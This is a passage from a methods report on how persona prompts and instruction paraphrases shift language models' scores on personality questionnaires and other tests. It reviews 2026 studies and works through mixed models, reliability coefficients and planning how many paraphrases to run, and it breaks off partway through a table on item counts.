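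Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, tested the newest models in this group of studies. They took conversations in which real users had assigned a role, and rewrote each request with and without it, keeping the task and its constraints the same. One example asks for an emergency guideline on heart failure, with or without the role of cardiologist, and forbids commas. Software checked whether the responses obeyed such constraints, and a language model graded their content against a checklist that was the same for both versions. These are the changes for five of the eight models, in percentage points of each scale:

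| Model | Following constraints | Expert depth | Correctness of domain claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | −28.9 | +19.3 | +9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | −20.1 | +7.7 | +4.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −29.3 | +10.5 | +1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −17.0 | −0.2 | −4.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −30.1 | +1.0 | +0.5 |

The decline in how well models followed constraints is the best-supported result, since it occurred in all eight models and didn't depend on a judge's opinion. The gain in expert depth was large in the Qwen models and absent in Claude Sonnet 4.6. Ji and colleagues also warn that personas lead models to add unsupported details, but the evidence for this is weaker, since the score for avoiding such details fell by at most 2.5 points and rose slightly in two models.

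The first requests in each pair differed only in the role, but a simulated user then continued each conversation. The user's later messages depended on what the model had already written, so the two conversations could diverge. Differences after the first turn therefore show where each conversation led, not how a persona affects answers to a fixed set of questions. A questionnaire avoids this problem if each item starts a new conversation.

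*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) reports a similar trade-off, in which personas added depth but reduced clarity. The study compared four prompting conditions on 1,140 questions with 38 expert roles and found only small differences in overall quality. Personas did best on requests for advice in fields such as medicine and psychology, while plain prompts often did better on questions that needed a concise explanation.

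An average score can hide a gain in one quality and a loss in another. On ability tests with fixed answers, the evidence suggests that most expert personas have small effects, with occasional large losses. Personas more consistently improve the style and depth of open-ended answers, which multiple-choice tests don't measure.

Problems with following constraints also matter for questionnaires, because the model has to reply with a rating. Giving a single digit is easier than writing a guideline without commas, so compliance would probably drop less than in Ji and colleagues' study. But even a few invalid answers can bias the average. Suppose the archivist would have scored 1 on the most sociable items but grumbles instead of giving a number. Leaving those items out raises its average and makes it look more extraverted.

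### How the wording of a persona matters

To write a persona prompt, the tester has to choose a role and decide how to assign it, how much detail to include and where to put it.

Zheng and colleagues found that accuracy was slightly but significantly higher when the prompt gave the role to the audience instead of the model. A prompt such as "You are talking to a lawyer" doesn't ask the model to be a lawyer, so a tester who averaged over both kinds of prompt would be mixing two conditions rather than averaging over wordings of one persona.

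Length is harder to classify because a short and a long description of an archivist can assign the same role, but the longer one usually adds facts about the character. Hu and colleagues found that greater length increased both the gains and the losses, so it is safer to keep the wordings of a persona about equally long and to treat a much longer description as a separate condition.

They also compared placing the persona in the system prompt and in the user's message. For Llama, which they describe as highly optimized for system prompts, personas helped more and hurt less in the system prompt. For the Qwen and Mixtral models, placement made little difference. Testers should therefore keep the placement the same across personas, and those who want to describe a product should put the persona where the product puts it.

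Gupta and colleagues tried ten persona instructions and kept three that passed a simple check, in which they assigned the model a detailed identity and it had to answer questions about its attributes correctly. This is a sensible way to confirm that the model has taken in the persona. Without it, a tester can't tell whether a zero effect means that the role doesn't matter or that the model ignored it. But the resulting average applies only to instructions that pass the check. Users don't test their prompts this way, so the same roles may have weaker effects in ordinary use.

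### Personas and trait questionnaires

Serapio-García and colleagues used everyday descriptions to distinguish their simulated respondents, but they also used instructions to take on particular traits, and the questionnaire scores moved accordingly. An instruction to be outgoing should raise extraversion scores, while it is unclear how a fondness for remodeling homes would affect them.

Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues (2025), in *MindShift*, combined the two approaches. They used the MMPI-2, a clinical inventory of 567 true-or-false statements, and concentrated on 15 of its scales, including depression, anxiety, anger and low self-esteem. They took 100 everyday personas from a dataset of conversations, such as a vegetarian who likes swimming and whose father worked for Ford. They then added a description of one trait at one of three levels. For depression, the levels looked like this:

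| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Negative | "I am a positive person" |
| Weak | "I tend to have a passive personal attitude" |
| Strong | "I negatively evaluate my own prospects and abilities" |

Each model therefore completed 4,500 tests with an added trait (100 personas, 15 scales and three levels), as well as the baseline tests with the everyday personas alone. The researchers presented each statement separately, at temperature zero. For the strong level, the average shift on a scale is

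$$\Delta_{\text{strong}} = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\left(S_{\text{strong},i} - S_{\text{base},i}\right)$$

where S_strong,i is the score of persona i with the strong description and S_base,i is its score without it. Since every persona is compared with itself, the vegetarian's other characteristics cancel out unless they interact with the trait.

In the larger instruction-tuned Qwen2 and Llama 3 models, scores moved in the expected direction in 98 to 100 percent of cases for the strong descriptions and 95 to 97 percent for the negative ones. Smaller models were about 2 percent less accurate, and models without instruction tuning were about 4 percent less accurate.

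The baseline has no neutral sentence to match the added description, but the graded design largely makes up for this. The negative and strong descriptions moved the scores in opposite directions, whereas extra text alone should have moved them the same way. If the two descriptions are about the same length, comparing their scores also gives a better estimate of the trait's effect than comparing either with the shorter baseline.

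The design also had only one wording for each trait at each level, so a particular phrase could have caused some of the shift. The percentages don't measure the size of the shift, because a score that rises by one answer counts as much as one that rises by 20. The average shifts do measure it, and a tester should report both.

Vasiliuk and colleagues conclude that the MMPI is a valid tool for assessing personality traits in language models, but their results show only that a model can apply a description in its prompt to related test items. A model that has just read "I negatively evaluate my own prospects and abilities" has been given most of the answer to any statement about hopelessness. The shift in scores doesn't show what a score means when the prompt contains no such description, or whether the model's behavior would change along with its answers. The accuracy measure also covers only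 the scale that matches each description, so it would be the same if the depression text raised cynicism and anger just as much.

### Three uses of a persona

A persona can be what the tester wants to measure, something that contaminates the measurement, or a deliberate manipulation to check how the test works. Each use calls for a different comparison:

| Use | Question | What to compare the score with | Meaning of a shift from the no-persona score |
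|---|---|---|---|
| Target | How does the model answer in this role? | People who have the role, if the score is meant to represent them | Part of the result |
| Contaminant | How does the model answer with no role? | The no-persona score | An error |
| Manipulation | Does the score respond as it should? | Scores under opposite, graded or irrelevant personas | Evidence for or against the test, depending on the prediction |

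In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) tested whether a model could reproduce a persona. They used 272 Taiwanese university students' answers to seven questionnaires, on subjects such as empathy, loneliness and life satisfaction. They put one student's answers to one questionnaire in the prompt and asked the model to answer the other six as that student. The right standard here is the students' own answers rather than the model's default score, because the students differ from the model and from each other.

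Even when a model's average scores match human ones, its correlations between traits can be wrong. Hsu and colleagues tested 14 Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models and found that the larger ones reproduced the human pattern of correlations but exaggerated it. For Qwen2.5 14B Instruct, the slope relating the model's correlations to the human ones was 1.53, so if two human correlations differed by 0.20, the model's would typically differ by about 0.31. A simulated class of students could have the right average loneliness and life satisfaction but too strong a correlation between the two.

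A low score can also be correct when the tester is measuring how well a model plays a role. Salewski and colleagues had GPT-3.5 describe types of car as people of different ages, and used an image-recognition model to match the descriptions to photographs. The image-recognition model picked the right car about 4 percent of the time from descriptions GPT-3.5 wrote as a two-year-old, and 54.9 percent of the time from those it wrote as a 20-year-old. An expert description would have been a worse imitation of a two-year-old. But if the tester wanted to know how well GPT-3.5 can describe cars, the child persona would distort the score by hiding most of that ability.

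Gupta and colleagues' results for the physically disabled persona could be used for all three purposes. As a measure of GPT-3.5's reasoning, the lower score is too low, because the persona kept the model from giving answers it could otherwise give. It is also too low as a simulation of disabled people, since a physical disability is no reason to do worse at world history. As a manipulation, the persona is informative because the researchers predicted that accuracy shouldn't depend on identity, and the drop revealed a stereotype that the model's answers to direct questions had denied.

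On trait questionnaires, by contrast, a persona should usually change the score. If a strong description of depression leaves the depression score unchanged, either the model ignored the persona or the scale isn't responding to the trait. A large shift in the predicted direction makes both explanations less likely. But for a tester who wants the model's default depression score, the same shift is an error, and it grows as the model plays the role more faithfully.

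The tester should write down the intended use and the predicted direction of the shift before running the test. Otherwise, the tester can too easily describe a large shift afterward as convincing role-play, or a small one as evidence of a stable personality.

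## Separating shift from scatter in one experiment

In the archivist example, the persona lowered the score by exactly 1.1 points under all four instructions. In a real test, the persona's effect would vary a little between instructions, and it would also vary between models. To measure this variation, along with the average shift and the scatter between paraphrases, a tester can run every combination of model, persona and paraphrase and fit one statistical model to all the answers.

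### The crossed design

A crossed design includes every combination of the levels of its factors. For example, a tester might give the 44-item Big Five Inventory to ten models under three persona conditions (no persona, a neutral sentence and a tour guide), with five paraphrases of the instruction and three runs of every prompt. That makes 10 × 3 × 5 × 44 × 3 = 19,800 answers.

Unless the same five paraphrases appear in all three persona conditions, the tester can't separate the effect of the persona from that of the wording. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) shows how serious this problem can be. In the study, two language models each rewrote 1,000 complaints in the style of 36 personas, and a decision system's probability of granting a monetary remedy was recorded for each version. Persona effects that appeared in both models' rewrites accounted for only 1.58 percent of the variance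 within complaints. Another 38.9 percent was specific to particular combinations of complaint, persona and rewriting model. Each model had written only one version of each complaint per persona, so the persona's contribution to that 38.9 percent couldn't be separated from the effect of phrasing in individual rewrites. With a single rewriting model, all of it could have been mistaken for an effect of the persona.

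Repeated runs matter for a similar reason. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) warn in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* that studies with one response per prompt can overestimate the prompt's effect by attributing ordinary variation between runs to it. Interactions are especially hard to estimate from single runs because, as Stanford AIMS Lab explains, researchers with only one response per combination can't distinguish a model's peculiar reaction to an item from chance variation.

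Repeated runs can't replace paraphrases, however. In a small pilot in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), a language model graded 20 responses twice and gave identical scores, so its retest coefficient was 1. Zhu then simulated a grader that always gives the same scores under one phrasing but different scores when the phrasing changes. When the grader scored each response under three phrasings, the average coefficient was 0.865, because this design included the variation that repeated runs miss.

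### The mixed model

A mixed model contains both fixed and random effects. Persona is a fixed factor here, so the model estimates the effect of each persona, such as the tour guide. Paraphrase is a random factor, so the model treats the paraphrases as a sample and estimates how much their effects vary. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) describes how language researchers adopted mixed models to avoid treating a sample of sentences as the whole set, the mistake Clark identified.

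Let Y be the answer from model *m* in persona condition *c*, with paraphrase *p*, item *i* and run *r*, after reverse-scoring where necessary. The mixed model is

$$Y_{mcpir} = \mu + M_m + C_c + P_p + I_i + (MC)_{mc} + (MP)_{mp} + (MI)_{mi} + (CP)_{cp} + (CI)_{ci} + (PI)_{pi} + \delta_{mcpi} + \varepsilon_{mcpir}$$

Here μ is the overall average, the single letters are main effects, and the pairs in brackets are interactions. The term δ combines the more complicated interactions, and ε is the variation between runs of the same prompt.

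Messing uses a similar equation, with items and prompts as random factors, and fits it with lme4, a package for the statistics software R. In that package, the model above would be:

```
score ~ persona + (1|model) + (1|paraphrase) + (1|item)
  + (1|model:persona) + (1|model:paraphrase) + (1|model:item)
  + (1|persona:paraphrase) + (1|persona:item) + (1|paraphrase:item)
  + (1|model:persona:paraphrase:item)
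```

Messing treats the language models as fixed. The formula here treats them as random because a reliability coefficient is calculated from the variance between models. If the ten models are the only ones of interest, the tester can still calculate that variance, but it describes only those ten.

Leaving out the interactions may make the standard error of the shift too small, because the model then fixes the persona's effect at the same value for every paraphrase. Lin's workflow for psychology research gives a minimal version without interactions, but recommends letting the effect of the condition vary between items or sessions when the same item or session appears under several conditions, as every item and paraphrase does in a crossed design.

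The software may not be able to estimate all these terms when there are few levels. Stanford AIMS Lab suggests judging a term by whether it changes a conclusion about, say, reliability or ranking, because a statistically significant interaction may change neither.

### How each effect changes the scores

| Effect | Meaning | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Some models score higher on average | This is the difference a comparison of models looks for |
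| Persona | The persona moves every model by the same amount | Score levels change but rankings don't |
| Paraphrase | A wording moves every model by the same amount | Score levels change but rankings don't |
| Item | Some statements get higher ratings than others | Rankings don't change if every model answers the same items |
| Model × persona | The persona moves some models more than others | Rankings can differ between persona conditions |
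| Model × paraphrase | A wording moves some models more than others | Rankings can differ between wordings |
| Model × item | Models have different profiles across the items | Rankings can depend on the choice of items |
| Persona × paraphrase | The persona's effect depends on the wording | The estimate of the shift is less certain |
| Item × persona or paraphrase | The prompt moves some items more than others | The scale may measure something different |

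Suppose model A scores 3.2 and model B scores 3.4. If a new wording adds 0.3 to both, B is still ahead. If it adds 0.4 to A and nothing to B, A takes the lead.

An effect that differs by item is harder to notice, because the scale average may not change. A persona might raise a model's rating for being talkative by one point and lower its rating for being full of energy by the same amount. The extraversion score would stay the same, but it would now reflect talkativeness more and energy less. Stanford AIMS Lab treats an interaction between items and groups (here, the persona conditions) as a bias to look for, because two groups' totals are hard to compare when an item behaves differently for groups with the same level of the trait.

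*Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (Baihan Lin, 2026; not the Lin who wrote the workflow) clearly shows the difference between levels and rankings. The study applied 880 combinations of model, wording, answer format and scoring method to 189 interviews. The language models were the raters, so the patients were the objects of measurement and the choice of model was a facet.

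Typical configurations of two models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, were almost equally good at ranking patients. If one patient was above the screening threshold on a standard questionnaire and another was below it, the models scored the first higher about 80 percent of the time. But Qwen would have flagged 24 people in 100 for possible depression, and Mistral 80.

Among configurations in the study that ranked patients reasonably well, two chosen at random disagreed on 40 percent of the patients, and almost all of this disagreement came from one flagging more people than the other. Lin then made each configuration flag the same number of people, which removes differences in overall level. Those that scored patients by weighted averages over the answer options still disagreed on 18 percent, so they also differed in whom they rated as most depressed.

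Changing a single feature of the prompt could affect both levels and rankings. When Lin reversed the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", 20 percent of decisions changed at the original threshold. With the number flagged held constant, 21 percent changed, which a simple shift in level can't explain.

The scoring method partly determines how much a prompt's wording changes the ranking of models. *Flaw or Artifact?* compared seven models across 12 prompt templates and six benchmarks. Rankings were much more stable when a language model judged the answers than when software looked for an exact format. Some apparent interactions between model and prompt therefore occur because the software fails to recognize a correct answer, and better scoring can remove them.

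Larger changes to the prompt can make rankings less certain, even on tests with objective scoring. Messing reanalyzed Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks, using 17 models and six harnesses. The interaction between model and harness had a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. The published confidence intervals separated four of the 16 pairs of neighboring models on the leaderboard, but after Messing included this variation, the intervals overlapped for all 16. This result illustrates how an interaction can affect rankings, but it does not estimate the effect of rewording.

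The effect of a persona depends on both the model and the wording. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, changed one attribute of a persona at a time, such as its tolerance for risk, and measured how far the model's preference moved between two answers. They tested 57 attributes on seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each pair being a model before and after further training. In one pair, training strengthened the persona's effect in 157 of the 171 combinations of attribute and task, but weakened the effect of gender in all three kinds of task. A single multiplier for how strongly a model responds to personas would miss such differences.

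Zhou and colleagues measured persona effects before and after rewording the prompt. In all six models they tested, the effects measured under the old wording predicted the new effects less accurately than a relationship fitted to the new wording did. Changing only the examples in the prompt often reduced accuracy less than rewording it.

They also found that a high correlation can hide the problem. For each attribute, they calculated how much training had multiplied its effect, then compared these multipliers between wordings. The correlations were 0.97 to 0.99 when they included the multipliers' shared average, but only 0.15 to 0.63 after they removed it. The overall effect of training was therefore much more consistent across wordings than the pattern of which attributes it had affected most. The experiment used forced choices in small models, so the figures may not carry over to rating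 scales, but they are a good reason to include the persona interactions in the model.

### A worked example with one model

Suppose one chatbot gets the following extraversion scores, each averaged over items and runs. The example leaves out the neutral sentence to keep the arithmetic short.

| Paraphrase | No persona | Tour guide | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 | 3.9 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 3.7 | +0.6 |
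| 3 | 3.6 | 4.1 | +0.5 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 3.8 | +0.5 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 3.5 | +0.4 |
| Mean | 3.30 | 3.80 | +0.50 |
| Standard deviation | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

The persona shifted the scores up by 0.50 points and increased their scatter only slightly, from 0.21 points to 0.22.

To find the standard error of the shift, the tester divides the standard deviation of the differences by the square root of the number of paraphrases:

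$$SE = \frac{0.07}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 0.03$$

The standard error is small because the tester compared the two conditions under the same wording each time. Paraphrase 3 gives high scores in both columns and paraphrase 5 gives low ones, so most of the wording effect disappears when the tester subtracts one from the other. If the ten scores had come from ten different paraphrases, the standard error would have been

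$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.045}{5} + \frac{0.050}{5}} \approx 0.14$$

where 0.045 and 0.050 are the variances of the two columns. The estimated shift would still be 0.50, but more than four times less precise.

The mixed model splits the scatter in the same way. The wording effect common to both conditions has a variance of 0.045, while the interaction between persona and paraphrase, together with any remaining noise, has a variance of 0.0025. The shared wording effect cancels when one condition's score is subtracted from the other's on the same paraphrase. The variance of that difference is therefore twice 0.0025, or 0.005, and its square root is about 0.07, the value in the table.

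The standard error reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of instruction. The tour guide persona has only one wording, so the tester can't separate the persona's effect from the effect of that wording. The tester could do so by writing a separate set of wordings for each persona and treating wording as another random facet.

The result also comes from only one chatbot. Suppose a second chatbot scores 3.50 without the persona and 3.60 with it. The average shift for the two is 0.30, but the second chatbot is more extraverted than the first by default and less extraverted as a tour guide. Reporting only the average would hide this change in their order.

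### Reliability with one paraphrase

The variance components also give the reliability of a comparison between models. Suppose a study of many models, all tested without a persona, finds these variances for scores on the whole scale:

| Source | Variance |
|---|---|
| Model | 0.10 |
| Paraphrase | 0.03 |
| Model × paraphrase | 0.05 |
| Residual | 0.02 |

If every model takes the test with the same paraphrase, the paraphrase's main effect adds the same amount to every score. It can't change the ranking, so it doesn't count as error. The reliability for ranking is

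$$\frac{0.10}{0.10 + 0.05 + 0.02} = 0.59$$

If the tester cares about the score itself, perhaps because a company has set a maximum of 3.5, the paraphrase's main effect counts too:

$$\frac{0.10}{0.10 + 0.03 + 0.05 + 0.02} = 0.50$$

Generalizability theory calls the figure for rankings a generalizability coefficient and the figure for score levels an index of dependability. The index of dependability, the lower of the two, also applies to rankings of models that use scores from different papers, because each paper's prompt adds its own amount to the score and these amounts no longer cancel.

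A reliability of 0.50 means that the error variance equals the variance between models. Both standard deviations are 0.32 points here, so a model that scores 0.32 points above average could easily be an average model with a favorable prompt. Averaging over more paraphrases would raise both coefficients.

These variance components are more favorable than those in Baihan Lin's study, where stable differences between patients accounted for 10.5 percent of the variance in summed symptom scores and the choice of model accounted for 30.0 percent. In that study, a score from a single model, wording, format and view of the conversation had a dependability of 0.11.

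Estimates of real variance components are also uncertain, particularly the one for paraphrases. Zhu simulated 200 studies with three phrasings each, in which the true phrasing variance was 0.175. The estimates had a standard deviation of 0.183, so a single study could easily have estimated a variance near zero or twice the true value.

If the tour guide persona adds 0.50 points to every model's score, the coefficients stay at 0.59 and 0.50, just as a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos high is still reliable. But every score is half a point too high as a measure of the model's default extraversion. The index of dependability doesn't include this error because the persona is fixed, and the variances describe only scores under that persona.

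A shift that varies by model does change the coefficients, sometimes in a misleading direction. Suppose the persona adds 0.50 points on average but the amount has a standard deviation of 0.30 between models, unrelated to their default scores. The variance between models under the persona rises from 0.10 to 0.19, and the reliability for ranking rises to

$$\frac{0.19}{0.19 + 0.05 + 0.02} = 0.73$$

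The test separates the models better when they play tour guides. But nearly half of the variance between them then comes from how strongly they react to the persona, so the higher coefficient is no reason to trust the test to rank how they behave without the persona.

### Counting personas as respondents

Testers sometimes get a much higher coefficient from the same questionnaire by counting each combination of model and persona as a separate respondent. Suppose they add a wide range of personas, from recluses to party hosts, and that differences between these personas have a variance of 0.60. If the error stays the same and each persona has the same effect on every model, the reliability for ranking is

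$$\frac{0.10 + 0.60}{0.10 + 0.60 + 0.05 + 0.02} = 0.91$$

The coefficient has risen because recluses and party hosts are easy to tell apart, not because the test has become better at distinguishing models. The difference between recluses and party hosts supplies 0.60 of the 0.70 in the numerator. If the models all had the same average score and the error were unchanged, the coefficient would still be 0.60/0.67, or 0.90. A coefficient of 0.91 is therefore weak evidence that the questionnaire can rank models.

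The relevant figure for comparing models without a persona is still 0.59. The 0.91 is relevant to whether the test can separate these simulated characters, which a researcher who wants to simulate a population may need to know.

Zhu shows how much the choice of respondents can affect a reliability coefficient. In a simulation of checklist grading, the grader's error rate stayed at 4.72 percent of verdicts, and only the spread in quality among the responses changed. An internal-consistency coefficient rose from 0.01 when the responses were equally good to 0.68 when their quality varied widely. Zhu therefore recommends reporting the spread of the graded responses with any reliability figure. For a questionnaire, the equivalent is to report the variance between models and the variance between personas separately, so readers can calculate the coefficient they need.

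### Comparing a persona with four other prompt components

Schwager and colleagues used a crossed design to compare the effect of changing the persona with the effect of changing parts of the prompt that shouldn't matter. They used five versions of each component:

| Component | The five versions | Should it change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Five characters from a public dataset | Yes |
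| Persona wording | The original description and four rewrites | No |
| Task instruction | Instructions adapted from earlier research | No |
| Item wording | The original item and four of Tosato and colleagues' paraphrases | No |
| Option symbols | 1–5, I–V, A–E, a–e and x1–x5 | No |

This makes 5⁵, or 3,125, prompts for each item. The researchers gave them to 13 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen3, Ministral 3 and Gemma 4 families. They used the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad, switched off reasoning, and read the models' probabilities for the five answer options.

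They compared these probabilities with the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest amount of movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. For a five-point scale, it is

$$W_1 = \sum_{k=1}^{4} \left| F(k) - G(k) \right|$$

where F(k) and G(k) are the probabilities of an answer of *k* or lower under the two prompts. If one prompt always produces a 3 and another always produces a 4, the distance is 1. It is also 1 if one prompt always produces a 4 and another produces a 3 half the time and a 5 the other half, although both average 4. The measure therefore picks up changes in spread as well as in the average. It has no sign, so it doesn't show whether an instruction raised or lowered the scores.

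With the persona and the item held constant, responses to two prompts that should have been equivalent differed by an average of 0.50 to 1.05 scale points on the Big Five Inventory, depending on the model. The differences were larger on the Short Dark Triad for 12 of the 13 models. Larger Llama and Qwen models were more stable. The smallest Qwen model had the highest average difference, 1.05, and the largest had 0.58. In the Ministral and Gemma families, the smallest model was the most stable.

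Schwager and colleagues then changed one component at a time. In almost all the models, changing the task instruction or the option symbols moved the answers more than rewording the persona or the item did. Qwen models were especially sensitive to the instruction, and Llama models to the symbols. Some components had almost no effect on the smallest Llama model, which they interpret as a failure to process those components rather than as stability.

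To compare the persona with everything else, they calculated the share of the total variation that each component explains. For N prompts with distances d between them, the total variation and the part explained by component *k* are

$$SS_T = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}^2 \qquad\qquad R_k^2 = \frac{SS_T - SS_W(k)}{SS_T}$$

SS_W(k) is the variation that remains among prompts with the same version of component *k*. If prompts with the same persona give very similar answers and prompts with different personas don't, the persona explains a large share. The artifact share then compares the four components that shouldn't matter with the persona:

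$$ASV = \frac{\sum_{k \in A} R_k^2}{\sum_{k \in A} R_k^2 + R_{\text{persona}}^2}$$

where A is the set of those four components. Suppose the persona explains 20 percent of the variation in an item, and the persona wording, instruction, item wording and symbols explain 2, 15, 3 and 10 percent. The artifact share is 30/(30 + 20), or 60 percent.

The artifact share was above 50 percent for most models and most items on the Big Five Inventory. Larger models responded more to the persona, but even those with 14 billion parameters had items above 50 percent. On the Short Dark Triad, the median artifact share was between 80 and 100 percent in most models. Failure to follow the answer format does not fully explain these results, since Qwen3 8B put only 0.1 percent of its probability outside the five options, yet its answers on the Big Five Inventory differed by an average of 0.63 points between equivalent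 prompts.

The 50 percent line has limited meaning because the formula compares the sum of four artifact components with the persona alone. Five equal effects would give an artifact share of 80 percent. A share of 60 percent can therefore mean that the persona mattered more than any other single component, as in the example above. The formula also leaves out unexplained variation, so the share would still be 60 percent if the persona explained 2 percent of the variation, the artifacts together explained 3 percent, and the other 95 percent was unexplained.

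The personas may also have contained little information about the traits. One of them is a 28-year-old DIY enthusiast who likes street photography and yoga, puts off reviewing her finances and codes late at night. These details give the model some information about her conscientiousness but very little about whether she is manipulative. If five personas give the model no reason to answer an item differently, a good test should find little difference between them, and the artifact share will be high even if the wording effects are small. Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that weak trait content could have made the results worse. Repeating the study with descriptions written to differ on each trait, like the graded ones in *MindShift*, would show how much worse.

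Some of the supposedly equivalent versions also differ in meaning. The original description of the DIY enthusiast mentions procrastination over finances, while one rewrite mentions financial struggles and "the heavy weight of economic pressure", which could reasonably make her more anxious. One instruction announces a psychological evaluation, which could lead the model to recognize the test, and another tells it to answer in a way that matches its description, which could strengthen role-play. Both effects would be systematic shifts. The option symbols are easier to defend as equivalent, and they were among the components with the largest effects, so differences in meaning can't explain the whole result.

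The analysis covers main effects only. Token probabilities have no sampling noise, so most of the variation it leaves unexplained must come from interactions between components. The instruction to match the description, for example, might make the five personas differ more than the other instructions do. Estimating that interaction separately would show whether the persona has a weak effect under every instruction or a strong effect under some. The analysis also treats each model separately, so its results don't show whether the artifacts would change a ranking of models.

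The experiment didn't include larger or commercial models, and it didn't test the effect of reversing the order of the options or moving the persona between the system prompt and the user's message. The method would work on commercial models that don't provide token probabilities, because a tester can estimate the distribution of answers by running each prompt many times and correcting the distances for variation between runs.

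## Choosing how many prompts to run and stating the uncertainty

With one paraphrase, the invented variances gave a reliability of 0.59 for ranking models and 0.50 for score levels. A tester can estimate variances like these in a small pilot, use them to predict the reliability of a larger test, and then decide how many paraphrases to run. Generalizability theory calls this prediction a decision study, or D-study, and Stanford AIMS Lab teaches it as a way of "sizing items and raters to a target reliability".

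### Projecting from a pilot

Averaging over independent draws divides their variance by the number of draws. In a D-study, the tester therefore divides each source of error by the number of levels the planned test will average over. With V paraphrases and one run of each, the two reliabilities are

$$\text{ranking} = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{MP}^2 + \sigma_R^2}{V}} \qquad\qquad \text{score level} = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_P^2 + \sigma_{MP}^2 + \sigma_R^2}{V}}$$

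The example had variances of 0.10 for models (M), 0.03 for paraphrases (P), 0.05 for their interaction (MP) and 0.02 for the residual (R). Averaging over five paraphrases divides the interaction and residual variances by five but leaves the model variance unchanged, so the reliability for ranking is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.07/5), or 0.88.

| Paraphrases | Reliability for ranking | Reliability for score levels | 95% interval for one model's score |
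|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.50 | ±0.62 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.83 | ±0.28 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.91 | ±0.20 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.95 | ±0.14 |

The last column is 1.96 times the square root of 0.10/V, where 0.10 is the sum of the three error variances. The first few paraphrases narrow the interval most. Quadrupling the number of paraphrases from five to 20 only halves it.

A tester can also start from a target reliability r. The number of paraphrases must then be at least r/(1 − r) times the ratio of error variance to model variance. For a reliability of 0.90, score levels require 9 × 0.10/0.10 = 9 paraphrases, and ranking requires 9 × 0.07/0.10 = 6.3, which rounds up to 7.

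Repeated runs of one paraphrase are a poor substitute for more paraphrases. Ten runs of one paraphrase take as many model calls as one run of each of ten paraphrases, but they can only reduce the residual. Even if the whole residual were variation between runs, ten runs would raise the reliability for ranking from 0.59 to only 0.66, compared with 0.93 for the ten paraphrases.

A test with a high reliability coefficient can still fail to separate two models. When two models answer the same five paraphrases, the difference between their scores has an error variance of 2 × 0.07/5, which gives a standard error of 0.17. Their scores would have to differ by about 0.33 points for a 95 percent interval around the difference to exclude zero. The standard deviation between models is only 0.32, so the test couldn't tell many pairs apart even with a reliability of 0.88. The calculation leaves out the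 paraphrase's main effect, which cancels when both models answer the same paraphrases. Messing warns that using the score-level formula for comparisons overstates such shared sources of error.

None of these additions reduces the shift a persona causes. If the tester runs every paraphrase with the tour guide persona, a model with a default score of 3.30 will average about 3.80, however many paraphrases there are. A small test's interval of 3.80 ± 0.62 includes the default score, but a larger test's interval of 3.80 ± 0.20 does not. The larger test is just as far off as an estimate of default extraversion, but its narrower interval makes it look more certain.

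### How large the pilot has to be

Messing's current guide recommends a pilot with at least 30 items, three prompt variants and three runs of each combination, plus at least two judge models if a language model scores the answers. That makes about 540 calls, or 270 without a judge. A more technical part of the paper sets the minimum at five runs. The items should come from the setting where the tester will use the results, and if the test is an existing benchmark, its original prompt should be one of the variants.

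Messing describes the variance due to prompts as the hardest component to estimate. In simulations, the estimate had a bias of 4 to 5 percent with two variants and less than 4 percent with three or more. These figures are average errors over a thousand simulated pilots, and the estimate from the one pilot a tester runs can be much further off. Zhu's simulation with three phrasings showed that one study's estimate can easily be near zero or twice the true value.

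Such an error carries over into the plan. Suppose the pilot estimates the interaction between model and paraphrase as 0.05, but the true value is 0.10. Five paraphrases will then give a reliability for ranking of 0.81 instead of the predicted 0.88. It is sensible to repeat the calculation with twice the estimated interaction and choose a number of paraphrases that still gives acceptable reliability.

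A pilot is better at showing what to add than at predicting the exact gain. In Messing's main simulation, it identified the most useful addition 98 percent of the time. Its accuracy in choosing between more prompts and more runs fell to near chance when the two contributed equally, but a wrong choice does little harm in that case.

Messing also simulated a low-noise "frontier" model and a noisier, cheaper one, and used each model's variances to plan a test of the other. The variances were off by 55 to 59 percent in one direction and 127 to 154 percent in the other, yet the recommended addition was wrong only 9 to 13 percent of the time. A pilot on an older model can therefore help decide where to spend money when testing a newer one, but the error bars have to come from data on the newer model.

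For a questionnaire, the tester may do better to use more paraphrases and fewer runs. With the 44-item Big Five Inventory, three paraphrases and three runs take 396 calls per model, while five paraphrases and two runs take 440. Two runs are enough to separate run-to-run variation from the rest, and the extra paraphrases improve the weakest estimate. The pilot also has to include several models if it is meant to predict how well the test ranks them.

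### More items under one prompt

Recall the laboratory whose instruction gives a chatbot a score of 3.8, when the average over equally good instructions is 3.5. Suppose the laboratory samples extraversion items from a large pool and the ratings have a standard deviation of 1. A conventional 95 percent interval, based on the number of items alone, would look like this:

| Items | 95% interval | Includes 3.5? |
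|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.41 to 4.19 | Yes |
| 100 | 3.60 to 4.00 | No |
| 400 | 3.70 to 3.90 | No |

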